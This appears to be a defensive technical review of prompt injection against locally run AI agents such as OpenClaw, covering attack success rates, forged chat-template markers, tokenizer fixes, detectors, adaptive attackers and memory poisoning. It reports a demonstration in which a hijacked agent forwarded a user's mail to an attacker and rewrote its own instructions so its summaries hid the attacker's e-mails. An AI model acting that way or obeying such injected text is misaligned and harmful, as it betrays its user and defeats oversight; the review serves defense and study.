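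The effect of size in their results also depends on the model family. Llama-3.1-8B, at 22.0%, was safer than the 3-billion-parameter Llama, and Gemma-3-27B, at 13.8%, was safer than Gemma-3-12B, at 18.7%. The larger Qwen models were less safe, with the rate rising from 10.4% at 4 billion parameters to 25.7% at 32 billion, although the smallest model belonged to a newer generation.

Brooker (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Aviation NOTAM Assessment*, found no trend with model size. Seven open-weight models, from 8 to 120 billion parameters, assessed notices that warn pilots of hazards such as closed runways. The injections contained false permissions or exemptions, and they succeeded between 52.9% and 63.9% of the time, depending on the model, with overlapping margins of error. The models made no tool calls and could fail simply by believing a false statement, which a capable model can do as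 easily as a weak one.

Training probably explains much of the remaining variation between models. LFM2.5-2.6B and Granite-4.2-8B completed 72.2% and 75.3% of Xu and colleagues' user tasks, but LFM carried out 115 attacks and Granite 296. Gemma-4-12B carried out three times as many attacks as Qwen3.5-9B and completed fewer user tasks.

OpenClaw's warning is therefore right about simple requests, which weaker models seem more likely to obey, but it is a poor guide to attacks that take several steps. It is also becoming less useful because the newest small models are competent enough to carry out such attacks. Someone choosing a model for the laptop would learn more from its attack success rate and benign utility than from its size. Both measures matter because an attack success rate near zero is reassuring only if the model can also do its job.

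### A low success rate and many attempts

The competition that OpenClaw cites offered $40,000 in prizes to people who could hijack 13 leading models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 8,648 of 271,588 attempts by 464 participants succeeded. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and left it out of its final reply. Every model was hijacked at least once, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer versions have since replaced both of those models.

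A model's family and training mattered more than its general ability. Scores on a graduate-level science test correlated only weakly with attack success (r = −0.31), and the correlation could easily be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar science scores but different attack success rates (4.8% for Kimi). Within the Claude family, more capable models resisted attacks better, and OpenClaw's claim that model choice is a meaningful protection relies on this pattern.

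Dziemian and colleagues regard their rates as an upper bound, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew which tool call they had to trigger. But the averages also include beginners and failed drafts. The researchers later reran a selection of successful attacks against all the models. The 44 attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. A practiced attacker who reuses proven text could do much better than the average participant.

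Even the lowest rate becomes a concern with enough attempts. If each hostile item succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n items succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.5%, the chance that at least one of 200 hostile items succeeds is about 63%. At the 20.6% that Xu and colleagues measured for the laptop's model, the chance is about 50% with three items and about 90% with ten.

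Real attempts aren't fully independent. A model that always picks the most likely token will usually respond the same way to the same e-mail, so an attacker has to vary the text or the situation. Also, n is the number of hostile items only. A parent who receives nothing worse than advertising may never get one, but an attacker who targets that parent can send 200 variations for almost nothing.

### Marking untrusted text

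The simplest defenses change the prompt. A harness can put delimiters around each tool result and tell the model that everything inside them is data. OpenClaw does this with boundary markers and a label that identifies the source as external. To counter a separate attack, it also removes text that imitates the chat template's markers. A harness can also repeat the user's request after each tool result, so that the attacker's text isn't the last thing the model reads.

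Xu and colleagues tested AgentDojo's built-in defenses on eight models, seven of them small. These are the averages:

| Defense | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success rate | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.2% | 37.4% | 16.9% | 32,500 |
| Marking tool results | 43.7% | 36.7% | 16.5% | 30,000 |
| Repeating the request | 47.6% | 40.3% | 13.0% | 83,100 |
| Limiting the tools | 32.7% | 31.2% | 3.0% | 11,100 |
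| Detector | 26.7% | 19.5% | 3.0% | 23,000 |

Marking had almost no effect. Repeating the request stopped about a quarter of the attacks but used two and a half times as many tokens. On a laptop that processes 1,000 prompt tokens per second, the extra tokens would add as much as 50 seconds to each task, though less if the server can reuse its key-value cache between turns.

To limit the tools, the harness has the model first pick the ones it expects to need, then withholds the rest. This stopped most attacks and saved tokens, but small models often left out a tool that the task required. Choosing the tools by hand, as with the homework reminder, avoids this problem.

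Other studies found that marking and warnings worked much better. Brooker tested an introduction that labeled the notices as untrusted, using four open-weight models. It cut the attack success rate from 58.0% to 9.1% in one run, but only from 37.7% to 19.6% on a freshly generated set. Nguyen and colleagues tried several defenses on five models, choosing tasks and attacks for which agents were especially vulnerable. Delimiters lowered the average success rate from 58.2% to 25.7%, and explicit instructions to disregard planted commands lowered it to 14.3%. With those instructions, the success rate for Qwen3-4B was 1.4%, but Gemma-3-12B lost 16.9 percentage points of utility, which is a lot for a model that already struggles with long tasks.

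Yin and colleagues got a very different result with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. A warning in the prompt reduced the success rate of a plainly worded injection only from 63% to 61%. Their model answered questions and summarized documents, and the injections asked it to add things like an advertisement or a phishing link to its answer. A request to add a sentence to a summary resembles the user's task more closely than a command to upload a private key does, so it may be harder for the model to recognize that the request didn't come from the user.

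All these attacks used fixed wording, but a serious attacker can change it. PISmith, an automated attacker built by Yin and colleagues, is a 4-billion-parameter model that learned by trial and error to write injections that get past a particular defense, using only the target's replies. Against the Qwen3 model, it succeeded on 92% of single attempts without a defense, 92% with the warning and 91% with the request repeated. In *AUTOPI*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) describe the same pattern in earlier research. Attackers who adapted to their target succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of twelve defenses, although attack success rates for most of the twelve were originally reported as near zero.

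### Detector models

A detector is a separate model that reads each tool result before the agent does and withholds or cleans anything that looks like an injection. In Xu and colleagues' tests, AgentDojo's detector cut attack success from 16.9% to 3.0%. But benign utility, the share of tasks completed with no attacker present, fell from 47.2% to 26.7%, a loss of more than 40 of every 100 tasks the agents could complete without the detector. The lower token count in the table is therefore not a benefit when the agent fails to complete the task.

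False alarms are hard to avoid when injections are rare. Suppose a detector caught every injection and wrongly flagged 1% of clean pages. At the rate that Khodayari and colleagues found on the web, a million pages would produce 8 correct warnings and about 10,000 false ones. False alarms are probably even more common in an inbox, because legitimate mail is full of instructions.

The type of detector matters too. Nguyen and colleagues tested Llama Guard and Qwen Guard, which are designed to catch harmful content in chats. With either one, attacks still succeeded about 44% of the time, compared with 58.2% without a defense. Such filters can miss a request to copy a file to another server because it contains nothing offensive.

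Detectors built for prompt injection did better against fixed attacks in Yin and colleagues' tests. PromptGuard, a compact text classifier, reduced the success rate of the plain injection from 63% to 30%, and DataSentinel, which uses a full language model, reduced it to 26%. Performance on clean documents fell from 74% to 66% with PromptGuard and to 55% with DataSentinel. Against PISmith, the defenses that preserved utility were generally the easiest to break, and no defense tested was both useful and robust. PromptArmor, which asks another language model to find and remove injected text, did not reduce utility, but PISmith still succeeded against it 92% of the time.

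On an 8 GB graphics card, a detector also has to share memory with the agent. A compact classifier can avoid this by running on the laptop's processor, with little added delay. A detector that is itself a language model would leave less memory for the agent's context or require the server to load the two models in turn, which could make every e-mail noticeably slower to process.

A harness should add a detector's warnings to the prompt but leave out any message that the detector found nothing. Brooker combined a written rule with a simple text screen and put the screen's result in the prompt. When the screen missed an attack, the prompt included a message that no conflict had been found. One 27-billion-parameter model then flagged only 11 of 40 attacks, down from 23 with the rule alone, apparently because it took the message as clearance.

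For people who have to process untrusted mail, OpenClaw suggests a different kind of screening, in which a separate reader agent without powerful tools summarizes each message and the main agent sees only the summary. This requires another model call per message. It keeps the reader from doing damage directly, but small models in the web study sometimes obeyed an injection while summarizing, so hostile instructions can still end up in the summary.

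### Training a model to resist

Model developers can also train a model to resist injections. Meta-SecAlign does this with preference optimization. Each training example contains an injection and two possible answers, one that follows the user and one that follows the attacker. Training makes the first answer more probable and the second less so. The protection needs no extra tokens, memory or time on the laptop, but only the trained model has it, so the user can't add it to Qwen3.5-4B with a setting.

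The 8-billion-parameter version resists most fixed attacks but obeys most of PISmith's. Yin and colleagues found average success rates of 4% and 7% for two standard attacks across 13 sets of questions and documents. Automated searches that reworked each injection raised this to between 11% and 21%. PISmith reached 87% with a single attempt, and at least one of ten attempts nearly always worked. On InjecAgent, the model resisted almost every fixed attack but obeyed 99% of PISmith's.

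Yin and colleagues left the model out of their AgentDojo tests because it was too poor at agent tasks to give a meaningful result. It derives from Llama-3.1-8B, which completed only 20.6% of the user tasks in Xu and colleagues' tests even without an attack. A family that installed it for safety would probably find that it failed at most everyday tasks, such as sending homework reminders.

Changing the model's activations while it runs is a more experimental option. Yu and colleagues used Qwen-2.5-7B's internal distinction between instructions and data to steer it away from treating tool results as commands. In one test of function calls, malicious arguments fell from 88.2% to 12.4%, while accuracy on legitimate ones barely changed. But an adjustment that worked for one source of text, such as Slack messages, worked poorly on others. The method also needs access to the model's internal state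 during generation, which the ordinary interfaces of programs like Ollama don't provide.

Reasoning may help models resist prompt injection a little. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed the competition's successful attacks, 30% worked on Kimi K2 with reasoning and 35% without it. On a laptop, the extra reasoning tokens would slow down every turn.

Open weights give an attacker one more advantage over all of these defenses. PISmith needed 15,000 queries to learn how to beat Meta-SecAlign, and a company hosting a model might notice that many suspicious requests. Someone preparing an attack on Qwen3.5-4B can download the same file the parent downloaded and test attacks on it privately.

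## How chat-template markers let tool results pass as instructions

An injection written in ordinary sentences is still part of a tool result, and the model is trained to give tool results less weight. An attacker can try to get around this by imitating the markers that the chat template puts around each message. If the imitation works, the model reads the school newsletter as ending halfway down and treats the rest as a message from the harness's developers or from the parent.

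### How messages become tokens

The laptop's harness sends Ollama a list of messages, each with a role and some text. A typical server turns that list into the model's input in three steps:

1. The template joins the messages into one long string. It writes a marker before each message to open a turn and name the role, and another marker after the message to close the turn.
2. The tokenizer, the part of the server that converts text to tokens, searches the string for markers and replaces each one with a reserved token, a vocabulary entry that exists only for structure.
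3. The tokenizer splits the remaining text into subwords, the ordinary tokens for words and pieces of words, and passes the whole list of token numbers to the model.

The weakness is in step 2. If an e-mail contains the text of a marker, the tokenizer replaces it with the same reserved token that opens a real turn. Llama.cpp's developers point out that once the template has produced a plain string, nobody can tell the legitimate markers from the injected ones.

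The tokenizer could treat marker text in a tool result differently from a real marker. Qwen3's tokenizer can encode the 12-character marker that opens a turn as either one reserved token or six subwords. Both decode to the same text, so a log of the prompt looks the same either way.

Willison (2024), in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who compared this behavior to SQL injection attacks on databases. The comparison is closer here than for prompt injection in general, because a server can keep markers separate from text by inserting reserved tokens by number and never creating them from text. The French company Mistral AI designed its format this way. According to its *Control Tokens*, the tokenizer encodes each message on its own and inserts the role markers directly as numbers, so nothing a user types can produce one. But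 a server loses this protection if it builds one string and then searches it for markers, which is presumably why OpenClaw removes Mistral's markers from outside text along with those of other model families.

Companies that host models make this choice for their customers. According to OpenClaw's documentation, OpenAI and Anthropic already clean incoming requests. On the laptop, the choice is built into the inference server, and the parent has probably never heard of it.

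Marker text can also cause trouble by accident. If a programmer asks a local agent to summarize a web page about chat templates, the examples on the page could end the tool result early and lead the model to answer a question from one of the examples instead of summarizing the page.

### What forged markers add to an attack

*ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2025) measured how much this imitation helps an attacker. Developers increasingly train agents to rank their sources, with the system prompt first, then the user, then the model's own earlier replies, and tool results last. The model recognizes these sources largely by their markers, so forged markers can give text a higher rank than its true source has.

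Chang and colleagues wrapped the attacker's request in forged system and user messages and tested six open-weight models on AgentDojo and InjecAgent. On AgentDojo, plain injections succeeded 5.18% of the time on average, and injections with forged markers 32.05%. On InjecAgent, the forged markers roughly tripled the average success rate, from 15.13% to 45.90%. When the researchers forged a whole conversation in which the user and the assistant seemed to have already agreed to the request, the InjecAgent average reached 52.33%.

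A good score against plain injections can mislead. On AgentDojo, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b obeyed 0.3% of plain attacks but 51.4% of those with forged chat-template markers. For Grok-2, whose template has hardly any role markers, the rate rose only from 16.5% to 17.7% on InjecAgent. The attacks also disrupted users' own tasks. Kimi K2's utility under attack fell from 71.5% to 35.0%.

An attacker doesn't need to know which model the laptop runs, because markers copied from one model's template also worked on other models. They worked better the more the two templates resembled each other.

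However, all six models are far too large for a laptop. The comparison also doesn't show whether the forged marker's text or its tokens caused the difference, because adding the marker changes both. Chang and colleagues also tried markers made of look-alike characters, which a tokenizer doesn't recognize as markers. The attack's success rate on the largest Qwen3 model fell from 54.8% to 17.5%, no better than the plain attack, but this substitution also changed both the text and the tokens.

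### The same text with different tokens

Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, kept the text fixed and changed only the tokens. They took test cases from InjecAgent and prepared four versions of each one:

- **Reserved:** the forged markers reach the model as reserved tokens, as they do by default.
- **Subwords:** the text is identical, but the tokenizer encodes the forged markers as ordinary subwords.
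- **Reserved, same length:** the markers are reserved tokens, and the tokenizer cuts some ordinary words in the tool result into smaller pieces until the token count matches the subword version.
- **Plain:** the injection has no markers, only labels in ordinary words.

The third version is a control. Encoding the markers as subwords adds between 7 and 33 tokens, and a longer or oddly divided prompt might change a model's behavior by itself. The measure of interest is therefore

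gap = attack success (reserved, same length) − attack success (subwords).

Zhan and colleagues tested each model on 400 paired cases per attack type. The attacker tries to make the agent call a harmful tool in direct-harm cases and hand over the user's data in data-stealing cases. They ran every test three to five times and accepted a gap only if it was statistically significant in every run.

| Model and attack | Reserved | Reserved, same length | Subwords | Plain |
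|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, direct harm | 98.2% | 97.8% | 39.7% | 51.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, data stealing | 99.5% | 99.2% | 49.1% | 53.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, direct harm | 84.8% | 83.4% | 75.3% | 20.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, data stealing | 90.9% | 90.0% | 89.5% | 41.6% |
| GLM-4.5, direct harm | 71.5% | 71.1% | 11.1% | 0.0% |
| GLM-4.5, data stealing | 92.3% | 92.7% | 27.2% | 8.0% |
| Seed-OSS-36B, direct harm | 85.0% | 84.8% | 26.2% | 31.1% |
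| Seed-OSS-36B, data stealing | 76.9% | 78.6% | 39.3% | 57.8% |

On Llama-3.1-8B, GLM-4.5 and Seed-OSS-36B, encoding the forged markers as reserved tokens accounted for 39 to 66 percentage points of the attack's success. Adding the same markers as ordinary subword tokens made almost no difference. Llama obeyed the injected instructions less often with subword markers than with no markers, so a forged marker that fails to become a reserved token can make the attack less effective.

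The result held in several checks. Moving the extra tokens next to the markers still left a gap of more than 40 points on Llama, and a different inference engine produced almost the same gaps on Llama and Seed-OSS. Two other forged messages gave gaps of 55 and 62 points on Llama.

### Why Qwen3-8B is different

Encoding the markers as subwords lowered the success rate of direct-harm attacks on Qwen3-8B only from 84.8% to 75.3% and had no clear effect on data stealing. The markers still mattered, because the plain attack without them succeeded only 20.4% of the time, but Qwen3-8B could recognize the markers in a forged turn by their spelling.

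Zhan and colleagues tested this by capitalizing one letter in each subword marker, which kept the number of tokens the same. Success on Qwen3-8B fell by 39 points. On the other models, it rose or fell by less than 10 points.

Qwen3-8B seems to do most of this recognition in the reasoning it writes before it acts. When the researchers turned reasoning off, success with subword markers fell from 75.3% to 35.8%, while success with reserved tokens rose slightly, widening the gap from 8 points to 50. In a further test, the share of subword runs with no tool call rose from 25% to 64%.

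People often turn reasoning off on a laptop to save time. With Qwen3-8B, doing so would make a tokenizer fix much more valuable, but it gives no protection without the fix, since the reserved-token version of the attack still succeeded in about 87% of cases.

Deng and colleagues had made a similar comparison on Qwen3-8B earlier in 2026 and found no effect. When they split the markers into single characters, the probability that the model assigned to the attacker's tool call fell only from 100.00% to 99.99%. Zhan and colleagues got nearly the same result with that measure on their own cases, but the same split reduced the rate of completed attacks by 54 points. The starting probability was so close to 100% that this measure didn't reveal the drop.

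### A learned signal that a new turn has begun

A model first looks up each token's vector, a list of numbers learned in training. Zhan and colleagues kept every token in place and replaced only the vectors at the forged markers.

On Llama-3.1-8B, the attack normally succeeded 98.2% of the time. Replacing the marker's vector with the average of its subword vectors reduced this to 58.4%, while replacing it with the vector of a different reserved token left it at 96.1%. On Qwen3-8B, the success rate was 84.1% normally, 76.9% with the average and 86.9% with the other reserved token. The choice of reserved token therefore hardly matters, as long as a reserved token's vector is at that position.

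Zhan and colleagues suggest that forged markers work because of how models are trained. After a base model learns from ordinary text, developers train it on conversations so that it follows instructions. In those conversations, reserved markers appear only where a turn really begins or ends. A marker's vector therefore becomes a reliable sign that a new instruction follows, and a forged marker with the same vector has the same meaning to the model.

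They tested this on three pairs of models, each with a base version and an instruction-tuned version, by comparing logits, the scores that a model turns into probabilities. For each prompt, they subtracted the logit of the user's tool from that of the attacker's tool, then measured how much larger this difference was with reserved markers than with subwords. An increase of d multiplies the odds of the attacker's tool over the user's by e^d.

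| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | +0.15 | +7.82 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.46 | +0.68 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | −2.60 | +0.33 |

Every tuned version, but no base version, showed a meaningful preference for the reserved markers. The markers roughly double the odds for the tuned Qwen3-8B and multiply them by about 2,500 for Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model in the group. The second result is worrying, but one model can't show whether small models in general rely more on these markers.

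Developers can't simply train the preference away, because an agent has to detect where a turn begins. Training a model to follow roles also makes a forged role more useful to an attacker, unless the server keeps forged markers from becoming reserved tokens.

### Complete tasks

Zhan and colleagues found a smaller gap on AgentDojo's complete tasks. Across 409 test cases, each pairing a user task with an attacker's goal, the gap was 10.3 points on Qwen3-8B and 6.8 points on Qwen3-32B.

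Part of the reason is that attacks on complete tasks already fail more often, so a fix has fewer successful attacks to prevent. On Llama-3.1-8B's banking tasks, subword encoding reduced attack success from 22.5% to 6.7%, a drop of about 70%. On Qwen3-8B, it reduced attack success from 26.3% to 4.7% on travel tasks, but only from 21.0% to 18.4% on banking tasks.

This second set of tests covered four models. The gap was positive in all ten combinations of model and setting, but statistically significant in every run for only six. The reserved tokens matter for agents that complete whole tasks, but less than the single-step results suggest.

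### Fixing the tokenizer

The standard fix is an option in Hugging Face's tokenizer library that encodes the text of special tokens as subwords. The server has to apply it only to the untrusted parts of the prompt, because applying it to the whole prompt would also break up the template's genuine markers.

The option also covers only the tokens that a model's configuration file lists as special. Many models reserve other tokens to mark the start and end of tool calls, tool results or reasoning, but the file often lists these as ordinary additions to the vocabulary. The option then skips them without warning.

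Zhan and colleagues examined the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face, which use 67 distinct tokenizer configurations. In 33 of these configurations, used by 255 of the models, the option missed at least one such token that an attacker could place in a message. It missed six in Qwen3.5-4B, the example laptop's model, and none in Llama-3.1-8B.

An attacker can use the missed tokens to end a tool result early and start a false one. On the four models that Zhan and colleagues tested this way, using the reserved tokens raised the attack's success rate by 9.4 to 19.9 points. A forged tool result is still a weaker attack than a forged system message, succeeding about 25 points less often on Qwen3-8B.

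A more thorough fix encodes trusted and untrusted text separately and searches for markers only in the trusted text. Zhan and colleagues built an encoder that does this. It requires no training and loses no text, so an agent could still read a page about chat templates correctly. For a tool result that contains no marker text, it produces exactly the same tokens as before, which the researchers confirmed on 545 tool outputs from AgentDojo.

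The encoder also did not appear to make the agent less useful. The agent completed 69.0% of 57 ordinary tasks with it and 64.9% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The test could reliably detect only a difference of about 14 points, so it can't rule out a moderate loss, but there is little reason to expect one because the tokens were unchanged.

Developers who write such an encoder themselves need to test it on more than English text. Skipping the tokenizer's preparatory steps is an obvious shortcut that works on the markers, but it drops leading spaces, loses some accents and deletes emoji.

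### Removing marker text in the harness

A harness can't control how the server encodes text, but it can delete the markers before sending the text. OpenClaw does this for the role and turn markers of Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral, Phi and gpt-oss models. It deletes them where it wraps outside content, so the deletion covers fetched pages, e-mail, file contents and incoming chat messages.

Deleting the markers is the most practical defense for the laptop because it works with any server and uses no extra memory. However, it only covers markers on a list, so a model family with its own markers gets no protection until someone adds them. OpenClaw's description of the list mentions role and turn markers but not the tool-result markers that the Hugging Face option misses. Deletion also changes the text, which matters when a programmer's agent has to edit a chat template.

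OpenClaw has settings that disable the wrapping of outside content, and turning them on also lets chat-template markers through. The documentation recommends leaving these settings off and having the server split or escape special tokens if it can. OpenClaw's maintainers describe deleting the markers as closing one particular bypass, and do not present it as a replacement for approvals or sandboxing.

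### Attackers who adapt

These fixes work much better against prewritten attacks than against an attacker who adapts to them. Zhan and colleagues tested their encoder against a few fixed variations, then against an attacker who tried between 115 and 133 alternatives on each model and kept the best. The table shows the attacker's best success rate on direct-harm cases not used in the selection.

| Model | No defense | Encoder, fixed variations | Encoder, adaptive attacker |
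|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 85.7% | 74.9% | 81.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.0% | 52.8% | 92.2% |
| GLM-4.5 | 72.0% | 26.3% | 70.4% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 84.8% | 33.0% | 72.6% |

The adaptive attacker regained most of the success lost to the encoder, coming within 2 to 12 points of the undefended rate. The encoder keeps forged markers from becoming reserved tokens, but it doesn't change the model, which still responds to other text in similar ways. An attacker with a private copy of the model can also make a hundred or so attempts with very little work.

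A tokenizer fix in the server is still worth having because it takes almost no effort and stops the simplest form of the attack, which anyone can copy. But it doesn't justify giving the agent more freedom.

### What Ollama, llama.cpp and LM Studio do

The best evidence for any server comes from tests of vLLM, which is more common on large machines than on laptops. Zhan and colleagues put six markers into user messages and tool results in version 0.11.0, and all six reached the model as reserved tokens.

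llama.cpp has the beginnings of a proper fix. Its newer template engine includes a feature that its developers call input marking, which labels each piece of the finished prompt according to whether it came from the template or from the input. A server can then search only the template's pieces for markers. The developers mention two drawbacks. Some templates build a marker partly from the input, for example from the name of a role, and those markers stop working. Other templates add a space before each message, which then becomes a separate token and slightly changes what the model sees.

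The labels help only if the server uses them. In the April 2026 version of llama.cpp, *server-common.cpp*, which prepares prompts for the server, either recognized markers throughout a text prompt or not at all. Recognition had to be on for the template's own markers to work, so the server recognized forged ones too. For prompts with images or sound, the code always turned recognition on. llama.cpp's developers may have made the server use the labels since then.

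The evidence for Ollama is a single demonstration. In *Token Injection Crashing LLM Inference With Special Tokens*, a talk at the security conference Black Hat Europe, Ding (2025) crashed an Ollama server running Gemma 3 with one text message that contained marker text. Ding attributes the crash to the server processing control tokens and data in the same stream. The demonstration shows that Ollama turned message text into reserved tokens for at least one model, but not whether current versions do so for Qwen3.5-4B.

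OpenClaw lists LM Studio among the servers that sometimes parse marker text as structure, but gives no versions or test results. Ollama's absence from that list is weak evidence that it is safe, given Ding's demonstration.

A user can check whether a particular server and model treat marker text as reserved tokens. Ollama reports the number of tokens in each prompt, so the user can send a harmless message, send it again with ten copies of one of the model's markers on separate lines, and compare the counts. With Qwen3's turn marker, the copies would add about 10 tokens if the server reads them as reserved tokens and about 60 if it splits them into subwords, plus the line breaks. The messages should go directly to the server, because a harness such as OpenClaw might delete the markers first. The check should also cover the model's tool-result markers, which a server may treat differently,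 and it's worth repeating after an update or a change of model.

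## Memory, add-ons and model files: how hostile instructions persist

The attack in the school newsletter normally ends with the session, because the hidden request leaves the agent's context when the parent closes the conversation. The attacker then has to get the agent to read it again. But many agents keep notes between sessions, and their users install skills and tool servers written by strangers. Hostile text that gets into any of these is loaded again in later sessions as part of the user's own setup. A downloaded model file can contain hostile instructions before the first session.

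### How an e-mail becomes a memory

OpenClaw keeps its memory in ordinary text files. The agent writes daily notes, and an optional background process called "dreaming" collects recurring facts from them in MEMORY.md. The harness loads that file into every session, along with USER.md, which describes the user.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways text can get into an agent's memory. The agent may obey an explicit request to remember something, or follow a standing instruction in its system prompt to save whatever seems relevant. It may keep text when it compacts a long conversation. Some agents, including Hermes, also turn a finished task into a reusable procedure. In the last three cases, the model chooses what to keep and usually rewrites it, so the labels that marked an e-mail as outside text can disappear.

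Walsh's *Pwning OpenClaw and Other Agents with Prompt Laundering* describes an August 2026 demonstration by the security company IronCore Labs, in which an OpenClaw agent used ChatGPT 5.4 to summarize a mailbox every hour. Direct injections failed, and the agent often warned the user about them, but it also copied their contents into its daily notes without the warnings.

Walsh then sent e-mails over several days claiming that the attacker's address was the user's own second account. After a few of these, the hourly job wrote the claim into MEMORY.md and USER.md without requiring approval. The agent then began following instructions from that address. It changed its mail script to forward new messages to the attacker, and changed its own instructions so that the summaries no longer mentioned the attacker's e-mails.

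This was one success on one setup, so it doesn't give a success rate. Walsh also read the agent's logs to find out why some commands had failed, which an outside attacker couldn't do. An attentive user would have seen several warnings in the summaries. Still, deleting the suspicious e-mails didn't remove the notes, and deleting the notes afterward would not have repaired the mail script.

An attacker may need only one e-mail to plant a false memory in an agent. In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write such e-mails by testing them on a local copy of an agent. On OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, the attack succeeded in 87.5% of 56 test cases. An attack counted as successful only if the agent stored the false memory, gave no sign of it in its reply and acted on it in a later session.

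The harness, as well as the model, affects how often hostile instructions persist. Dash and colleagues ran the same 120-billion-parameter model in OpenClaw and Hermes. Hostile text got into memory in 34% of test cases with OpenClaw and 67% with Hermes. Once saved, it influenced a later session 17% of the time in OpenClaw and 65% in Hermes. Combining the two rates for each type of attack gives an overall success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes. Hermes saves to memory more readily and adds its memory to the system prompt at the start of each session. The OpenClaw agent they tested saw a memory only if it searched for it, so 5% is probably too low for a setup like Walsh's, which loads MEMORY.md every time.

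### Small models as note-takers

Small models are poor at recording who said what. In *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026), Xu, Xiao and colleagues had six models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters write memories from material that included hostile text. The prompt asked for helpful notes but didn't ask the models to track sources. In scenarios based on AgentDojo, 96% to 100% of the memories presented the attacker's text as the user's history, an established routine or something the user had confirmed. For example, a web page's advice to resume a certain workflow could become a note that the user always resumes it.

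Larger models are no better at resisting a false memory once it is stored. In *MemPoison*, Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested ten undefended models on 1,227 cases. Poisoned memories changed the behavior of Qwen3-8B in 64% of cases, Llama-3.1-8B in 61% and GPT-5 in 67%. Weak models often failed to complete the attacker's task on AgentDojo, but repeating a false web address from memory takes little skill.

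The obvious defense is to check each note before saving it. In Gao and colleagues' tests, these checks worked fairly well when a single note contained the whole attack. They often failed when the attacker spread a false claim over several harmless-looking notes, or when a note affected only one kind of task, such as a monthly report.

Prompt-injection detectors have a similar weakness. Dash and colleagues tested four, and the best caught 84% of attacks with recognizable signs, such as an explicit command to remember something, but only 43% of attacks that read like ordinary facts. That detector also relied on a 70-billion-parameter model, which wouldn't fit on the laptop.

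### Remembering a claim without acting on it

A warning in the prompt helps mainly before a hostile rule enters memory. In *When Malicious Instructions Persist*, Huang, Zhang and Jia (2026) told agents to ask the user before saving rules from outside sources or using stored rules to share information. In a calendar test on OpenClaw, the warning reduced the share of hostile PDFs that got a rule into memory from 53% to zero, and the share of hostile plain texts from 100% to 67%. But hostile rules already in memory worked 97% of the time with the warning, compared with 98% without it.

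A stronger defense has the harness record where each memory came from. Xu, Xiao and colleagues limit what a memory can authorize with a simple rule:

authority of a claim ≤ lowest authority among its sources.

Only the user's confirmation can raise that limit. The harness has to keep the record itself, because a hostile e-mail could contain a false claim that the user had confirmed its contents. Before a risky tool call, the harness checks which memory supplied details such as the recipient or account number, and blocks the call if that memory lacks the authority. In tests, no unauthorized high-risk action got through as long as the source records were correct.

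*Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) compared two ways of using source labels, showing them to the model and having the harness enforce them. Six models worked as office assistants in simulations of 60 sessions, with 150 planted items per model. The table shows how often a planted item later caused a wrong action.

| Model | No defense | Labels shown | Labels enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% |
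| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% |

Llama 4 Maverick, the only open-weight model in the group, is far too large for the laptop. Yet when a task called for action and only untrusted memories were available, it used them despite the labels in 347 of 349 cases. There is little reason to expect a 4-billion-parameter model to do better. The 5% of attacks that succeeded under enforcement all involved a simulated user who approved one bad request in ten.

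Enforcement takes some of the user's time. With no attacker present, the models completed 86% of requests without involving the user, compared with 89% to 100% without a defense. The user had to answer one question or give one confirmation for each legitimate fact from outside, such as a supplier's new bank account, and the harness then stored it as the user's own statement. The labels also let the harness delete every planted memory when Motwani withdrew the hostile documents, whereas at least two-thirds remained without labels.

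*ZoneClaw* (Ma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also divides the agent into separate roles. One role reads outside content and takes notes but can't act, and another acts but can't see those notes. A gatekeeper moves a claim into trusted memory only after checking it against what is already there. This reduced successful attacks from 372 to 6 in 480 trials, and the agent still completed the user's task in 458. The main tests used Claude Sonnet 4.6. On the laptop, the 4-billion-parameter model would have to act as the gatekeeper, and it might approve claims that a stronger model would reject.

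The homework reminder doesn't need long-term memory, so the parent can turn memory off for that job. For jobs that do need it, Walsh recommends making as many files as possible read-only for the agent and tracking changes to the memory files so the user can review what is new.

### Skills and plug-ins

A skill is a folder containing written instructions for a task and often some scripts. The harness shows the model a short description of each skill, and the model reads the full instructions when it needs them, then follows them using the tools it already has. If the agent can read the family's mail and run shell commands, a skill for converting recipes can include instructions to do both. Plug-ins are more powerful because their code can run inside the harness, even if the model never calls it.

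*ASTELD* (2026), a framework for classifying agents and their risks, uses the term "guidance injection" for hostile instructions in skill descriptions and in the output of tool servers. An agent already treats skills as a source of instructions, so hostile instructions placed there don't have to be disguised as part of an e-mail.

OpenClaw users can download skills from ClawHub, a public marketplace. Krebs on Security (2026) describes a researcher's experiment that showed how easily someone could attack users through the marketplace.

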